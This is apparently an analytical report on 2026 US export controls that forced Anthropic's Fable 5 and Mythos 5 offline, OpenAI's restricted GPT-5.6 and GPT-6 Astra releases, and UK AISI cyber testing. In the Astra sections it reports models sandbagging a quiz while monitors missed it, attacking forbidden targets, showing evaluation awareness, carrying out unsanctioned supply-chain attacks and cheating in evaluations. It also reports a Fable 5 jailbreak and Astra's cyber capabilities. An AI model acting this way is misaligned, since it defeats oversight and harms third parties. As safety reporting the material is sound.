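Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The Trump administration forced both models off the market after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and by Friday night no customer could use either. It acted ten days after President Trump signed the order for a voluntary review of new AI models, and it didn't publish the finding about the safeguards.

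### From release to shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

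Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House. According to Fortune (2026), he raised it on a call that officials had scheduled about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. An investor that volunteers damaging news about its own holding probably thinks the news is serious, so Jassy's report is weaker evidence of Amazon's concern if officials had asked for it. At least five other companies also called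 officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday, Bessent and other senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. Anthropic kept them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

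### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

US export law covers technology as well as goods. It allows the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

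The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction on foreign persons applied inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but a German engineer in Chicago on a work visa does, so on the department's reading Anthropic needed a licence before its models could answer her questions.

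US citizens could still legally use Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because foreign nationals in the US have American ones. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, so Anthropic may not know who they are. With a few weeks' notice, it could presumably have verified some customers' citizenship and kept serving them.

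The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

It isn't clear that the law extends this far. People using Fable 5 send and receive text, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, because the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by training its own on enough of the answers. But the rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls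 to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law already covered it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

An order like this also works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that acting after release may fail for open-source models, since people may already have their own copies.

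### The administration's case

The letter gave no reasons for the restrictions. It cited a rule on technology that could help foreign military intelligence. That rule covers only some countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials were worried, among other concerns, that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sources in the article also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company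 had refused to fix anything and said the first call gave no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down.

Officials apparently also worried about Chinese access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that an organisation had given China a way to access Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation this was or how the White House had learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

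That suspicion could explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but Mythos 5's partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the finding revealed little about the risk of letting them use it. A fear that Mythos was reaching China would be a reason to stop both models. Officials may also have treated the two as one product, since they share the same underlying model.

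### Anthropic's case and the specialists' letter

Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company said that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak. It said it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very hard to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring. It also said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

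Anthropic then tested other models on what Amazon had found. By its account, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only minor, previously known flaws and not the exploit code, so its critics had some reason to want the full report.

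Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that defenders need models to do this kind of work.

On Sunday 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted more than 100 signatories, and two days later Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signatories argued that the Mythos models weren't uniquely good at hacking and that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. There is a slight tension between these two points, because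 the closer the substitutes are, the less defenders lose when one model disappears.

The letter also doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. If that's right, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's abilities would be serious, and the company's defence depends on showing that this jailbreak didn't unlock them all. If the signatories are right, even a complete jailbreak would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

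### The test that would have settled it

Anthropic's comparison shows that nobody needed Fable 5 to get the results in Amazon's report, but not what else the same technique could have produced. If the researchers tried it only on simple flaws, weaker models would match Fable 5 on every one, even if the technique gave access to everything Fable 5 could do.

Anthropic responded that the technique reached only the "safety margin". The company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only some of the harmless requests. This is plausible, but Anthropic published no results from trying the technique on clearly harmful requests.

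The decisive experiment would have been to try the technique on Fable 5 with tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack, and count the successes. A success rate near zero would have supported Anthropic, and a rate near that of Mythos 5 would have supported the administration. Anthropic had everything it needed to run this test, and the government could have run it too if Amazon had shared the technique in full. Either side could have published the success rate without revealing how the technique worked.

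They would also have needed to know how easily others could find it. Amazon's researchers had it within two days of the launch, so it probably wasn't very hard for skilled people to find. It would be much stronger evidence of this if the five other companies found it independently, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether those companies were describing the same technique.

The test couldn't have settled the suspicion about China, because that would have required comparing Anthropic's access records with whatever intelligence the government held. Anthropic says officials never raised the subject.

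Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had prepared the technical evaluations, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had held every model to the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified session if necessary.

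According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said at a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

His answer is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a marginal role, and the White House official who claimed "proof" credited the NSA. Only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter. If CAISI relied on tests from before the launch, they couldn't have covered a jailbreak that Amazon hadn't yet reported. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic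 is the only source for CAISI's view, though the company would have been unwise to misstate it while depending on the department's goodwill.

On the public evidence, Amazon's finding alone probably didn't justify withdrawing both models. The government may have had better reasons that it kept secret.

### What changed before access returned

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach the wrong hands, and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered deemed exports, so Anthropic apparently didn't have to check the nationality of everyone working at those organisations.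 *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending the order after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, so the public went without it for 19 days. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the models as offline for 18 days, but that is the length of the order.

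By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried a hundred times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

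Lutnick's letter of 30 June emphasized Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

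After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

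## The restricted launches of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 family of models. It gave access only to a small group of customers because the Trump administration had asked it not to release the models more widely. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at hacking, with limits that OpenAI attributed to its own safety rules.

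### What OpenAI published about GPT-5.6, and what leaked

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) covers the three GPT‑5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with a few trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

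The post doesn't identify the officials or mention them approving anyone. Those details came from a staff memo and a question-and-answer session that leaked to The Information the day before. Babu, summarising the leak for Reuters, reported that the request arose from talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cited a source who named the same two offices, and called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

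OpenAI's account to the press falls between those in the post and the leak. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice the company shared names and the government gave feedback. If the feedback could include a refusal, "sharing" and "approving" describe the same arrangement. A rejected customer would show that it could, but none of these accounts mentions one. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the preview went to around 20 organisations, which OpenAI didn't name. The same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100.

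Altman later confirmed that he had held talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but only unnamed sources have described what Lutnick wanted before the launch. The two spoke two days beforehand. One of Axios' sources said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* says he warned Altman not to release it publicly without prior approval. Forbidding a release is quite different from checking that other officials have finished their tests, though the sources may have been describing the same call.

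Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. Testing can measure how well the model finds software flaws, but it can't determine whether a particular bank or software company should have it. Officials have to judge each customer separately, and they published no criteria for doing so.

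### From preview to public release

A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published tests partly support the comparison. OpenAI rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But when testers tried Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top level in its safety rules.

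On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide launch by OpenAI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had done further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Transformer described CAISI's role as peripheral. Both accounts could be right if CAISI ran the tests and people outside CAISI made the decision.

*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies.

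OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said in an interview that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, but he gave no details. The changes could have been to the model's safeguards, the list of customers or something minor. Some may have resulted from OpenAI's own findings, because it had also planned two more weeks of human red teaming before the wide launch. That plan also makes it hard to tell how much the government's request delayed the public release. The request may have had more effect on who could use the model during those two weeks.

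### What "Critical" means and requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. Each area has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
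- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

At this level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards during development as well as before release. A model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the company, either because an employee misused it or because it went beyond its instructions. In a similar incident in July that didn't involve Astra, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

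OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company makes this judgement about its own product, and no particular test score determines the outcome.

### From "cannot rule out" to the finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on testing. According to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI*, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.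 With GPT-5.6, the government had asked for restraint.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI published more detailed evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence because OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different one and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

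In laboratory tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of widely used software, standard research tools and a goal, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI withheld the products' names because users might not have installed fixes yet.

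Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI's experts also called their targets hardened. Perhaps the results differed because OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time, or because the two groups used the word differently. The browser episode shows that even specialists can overestimate a target's protection.

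It also isn't clear that a browser and an operating system amount to the "many" critical systems that the first condition requires. OpenAI may have had further results that it didn't publish, or it may have chosen the stricter category because the case was doubtful. Wrongly rating a model "Critical" is fairly harmless because it makes OpenAI add safeguards, although the label also makes a product sound impressive. The claim that the safeguards were good enough deserves more scrutiny, because an error there would put everyone else at risk.

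### The argument for releasing it anyway

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company's examples include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. In the rest of the published argument, OpenAI tries to show that the safeguards block both routes well enough.

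OpenAI first trained Astra to refuse malicious users. On a set of cyber prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. The test did not include the filters that screen conversations and block harmful answers in the released product. Four private red-teaming companies attacked the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and says it has put mitigations in place. Its staff had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, but their success suggests that the outside companies found nothing serious partly because they had less access.

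The other main protection is limiting who can use the strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers got access first, and more defenders were to follow through a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A criminal with a stolen Daybreak Blue account would therefore gain a great deal, though Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

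To assess the risk that Astra would act on its own, OpenAI relied mainly on tests of its behaviour. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave the model a very hard hacking task and left a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI later repeated the test and reported that Sol had legitimately solved 0.3% of its cases, which implies that it faced at least 286. If Astra faced as many, its true rate of misbehaviour in tests like this is probably below about 1%.

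Tests may differ from real work, and the model may notice. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding jobs, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% of the original traffic, which came from several models. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

A second AI system watches Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI considers this the weakest part of the argument. When Astra was told to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning missed this about nine times in ten. The same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Even the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which could see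 more than the reasoning, caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes that either model made on the quiz. When testers ordered Astra to attack the forbidden target, monitors that could see its actions caught every attack, probably because an attack is much more conspicuous than a wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

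Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, hardly affects the Critical finding, since a model can't fake a working exploit. But a model can hide an ability, so sandbagging does affect findings that Astra lacks one. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, and both conclusions assume that it wasn't sandbagging. OpenAI saw no sign that it was, but its monitors are poor at detecting such signs.

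### Which steps outsiders can inspect

| Step in OpenAI's argument | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Astra reaches the Critical level | Public benchmarks; the newly found flaws, once maintainers fix and describe them | Names and settings of the laboratory targets; records of the attacks |
| Ordinary users can't easily get its strongest cyber help | The released model's refusals, which any customer can test | New jailbreaks found internally; details that could help attackers |
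| Only suitable people get fuller access | The general conditions for applying | Who gets in, and how well the vetting works |
| Astra rarely exceeds its instructions | Descriptions and summary results of the tests | Most of the transcripts from OpenAI's internal tasks |
| Monitoring limits the damage if it does | Published failure rates and gaps in coverage | Most detections in real use |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The conclusion and a public summary | The full internal report |

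Customers are the best testers of the refusals, and thousands of them will try, including people OpenAI would never have hired. Anyone can obtain the public benchmarks, but the released model may refuse the tasks, so a researcher would need special access to reproduce OpenAI's scores.

The last row matters most because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and company leaders decided on it, after reading an internal Safeguards Report. The card contains only a summary of that report because the full version includes information that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but a weaker one for withholding how the group weighed the monitoring failures against the other protections, since that would be of little use to an attacker.

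### The federal review of Astra

Altman confirmed the federal review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published on the day of the release. He said the process was voluntary but "we of course did it", and called it "productive". In July he had predicted that the next model's review would go more smoothly than GPT-5.6's, and his comments suggest he thought it had.

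He didn't disclose a result. The public doesn't know whether the NSA's director or his colleagues found Astra to be a covered frontier model, how it scored on the classified benchmark, whether anyone objected, or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. In the system card's section on cyber capabilities, OpenAI describes tests by its own experts and by Irregular, but no federal tests. Its account of how leaders approved the safeguards doesn't mention the review either.

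The release came 27 days after the first public warning about Astra, so even if the government got access only at the time of that warning, it could have had most of the 30 days that the June order allows. The timing is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested the model. "Productive" could describe a review in which officials found a serious weakness and OpenAI fixed it, or one in which they mainly learned what the model could do for their own agencies.

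### Advice, pressure and approval

Officials give advice when a company can ignore them without consequences, apply pressure when it may refuse but expects to suffer for it, and give approval when it can't legally proceed without them. The June order ruled out mandatory licensing, so neither launch legally required approval under it.

OpenAI seems to have accepted the arrangement for GPT-5.6 under pressure. It objected publicly but agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, what it could do to a company that kept a model online against officials' wishes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar point in Roytburg and Nolan's reporting, arguing that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The White House was right that the law didn't require OpenAI to get permission,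 but that doesn't explain why the company waited for approval. The informality suits both sides in some ways. The company can blame a delay on the government, and if the model later does harm, officials can say the decision was the company's.

Astra's review looks more like advice than pressure. OpenAI announced the danger, delayed the model and limited its strongest functions under its own framework, and there is no public account of officials choosing its customers. It's odd that officials apparently screened customers for GPT-5.6, which couldn't complete a browser attack, but not for Astra, which could. By September the government had a settled framework and OpenAI had already imposed limits, so officials may have seen no need to intervene. Or they may have privately asked for those limits, in which case Astra's review involved pressure too.

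The consequences for a company that refuses would be better evidence than either side's description. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 in June and lost both of its newest models the same day, though through export law rather than the review. OpenAI hasn't publicly refused anything. Later in September it held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented that as its own choice, so it doesn't show what officials would have done if the company had wanted to release the model against their wishes.

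## Pre-release tests that the UK publishes in part

The result of the US government's review of GPT-6 Astra is secret, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model before its release and later published some of its findings. The British government launched the institute in November 2023 as part of its science and technology ministry, but the institute works closely with the intelligence services. For cyber tests it consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

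According to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information.

Much of the institute's pre-release testing remains unpublished. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025. By then, its blog had only two posts devoted to pre-release tests of a named model, both from late 2024. It has since published more, mostly about cyberattacks.

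### How UK AISI gets access

Companies give access voluntarily. Before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to letting the institute test their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Two years later, Narayan's answer still described the testing as voluntary.

UK AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute needs from a company: a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. The institute also wants to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results.

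The institute aims to report its findings to the company before the model's release. But it doesn't reveal its full methods, and it seeks guarantees that the company won't log the tests, since the company could train its next model on the logged questions. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might concern national security. The US nuclear agency handled a similar problem by sharing only summary scores and guidance with Anthropic. The post doesn't mention a right for companies to approve what the institute publishes about them, though companies presumably have some say over what counts as proprietary.

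Time also limits what the institute can test. The institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Full red teaming by experts can take several weeks. The institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, which would have allowed little beyond automated tests, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

Staff save time by designing each test and drafting the report before they get the model. This also makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. But the post doesn't mention publishing these plans, so outsiders can't compare them with the final reports.

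### Cyber scores and weapons trends

UK AISI publishes much more about how well individual models can hack than about what they know of chemical and biological weapons. Its 2026 blog posts include cyber results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3. By late October, it had filed two posts that year under chemistry and biology, which cover safeguards for open-weight protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools.

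AISI has reported chemistry and biology results for general-purpose models as trends over time. It compares the models' scores with those of people with doctorates or similar experience, who averaged 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. It found that leading models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up in chemistry.

Some of this difference is justified, because an attacker gains little from knowing a model's success rate on an invented company's network, whereas questions about pathogens may be sensitive in themselves. But that sensitivity is a reason to withhold the questions, not the scores. Anthropic published Mythos 5's score on virology questions next to the experts' average. The institute may worry about showing would-be poisoners which model to use, although it already gives hackers that information in its cyber posts.

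The Kimi K3 assessment, conducted jointly with CAISI, the US testing body, found that the model trailed the leading American ones. It appeared in July, after White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or for work published in Britain.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

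In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the three successful attempts each reached step 32, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came from the three attempts it completed.

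The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. It hadn't yet tested the model on a well-defended network, and said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against one. Help Net Security attributed a stronger claim to the institute at the time, that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack hardened networks.

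In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models solved it. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded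 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure problem cut one run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts is a small sample, but UK AISI publishes the count, so anyone can work out how much luck might have affected the result. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the observed share of successes over *n* attempts will usually fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed share falls within that distance. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%.

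| Model and range | Successes | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The two ranges overlap a great deal, so the rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better. If it was, a test of an early version can understate the capability of the model a company eventually releases.

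The same figures are relevant to whether Mythos Preview was dangerous enough for Anthropic to withhold. Epoch AI, a research group that collected the public evidence, notes that some sceptics thought GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The tie at 3 of 10 is consistent with that view. But with so few attempts, the models could tie even if one were several times as reliable as the other.

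A verdict alone is less informative than a count, because a result of 3 out of 10 could fairly be summarized as either "Mythos Preview can take over a company network" or "Mythos Preview cannot reliably take over a company network." The public has seen only summaries like these, without a count, from the American tests on classified systems.

A success count can still mislead if the test is badly designed. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some of Windows' protections were off and no security staff were watching, so we can't tell from twelve successes in twelve attempts how the models would have done without these advantages. In July the institute also reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations,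 so readers need to know how it checked each success as well as how many there were. These problems are publicly known because the institute disclosed them.

### Astra's attacks outside the rules

Before Astra's release, UK AISI also examined whether the model would stay within its instructions during a cyber test. It reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own systems. OpenAI's cyber filters were off so that the testers could see what the model would attempt without them. Other language models simulated its environment, and none of its actions reached a real system.

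AISI had reason to be careful because, by its own account, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier evaluation with internet access. OpenAI says AISI deliberately allowed that access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

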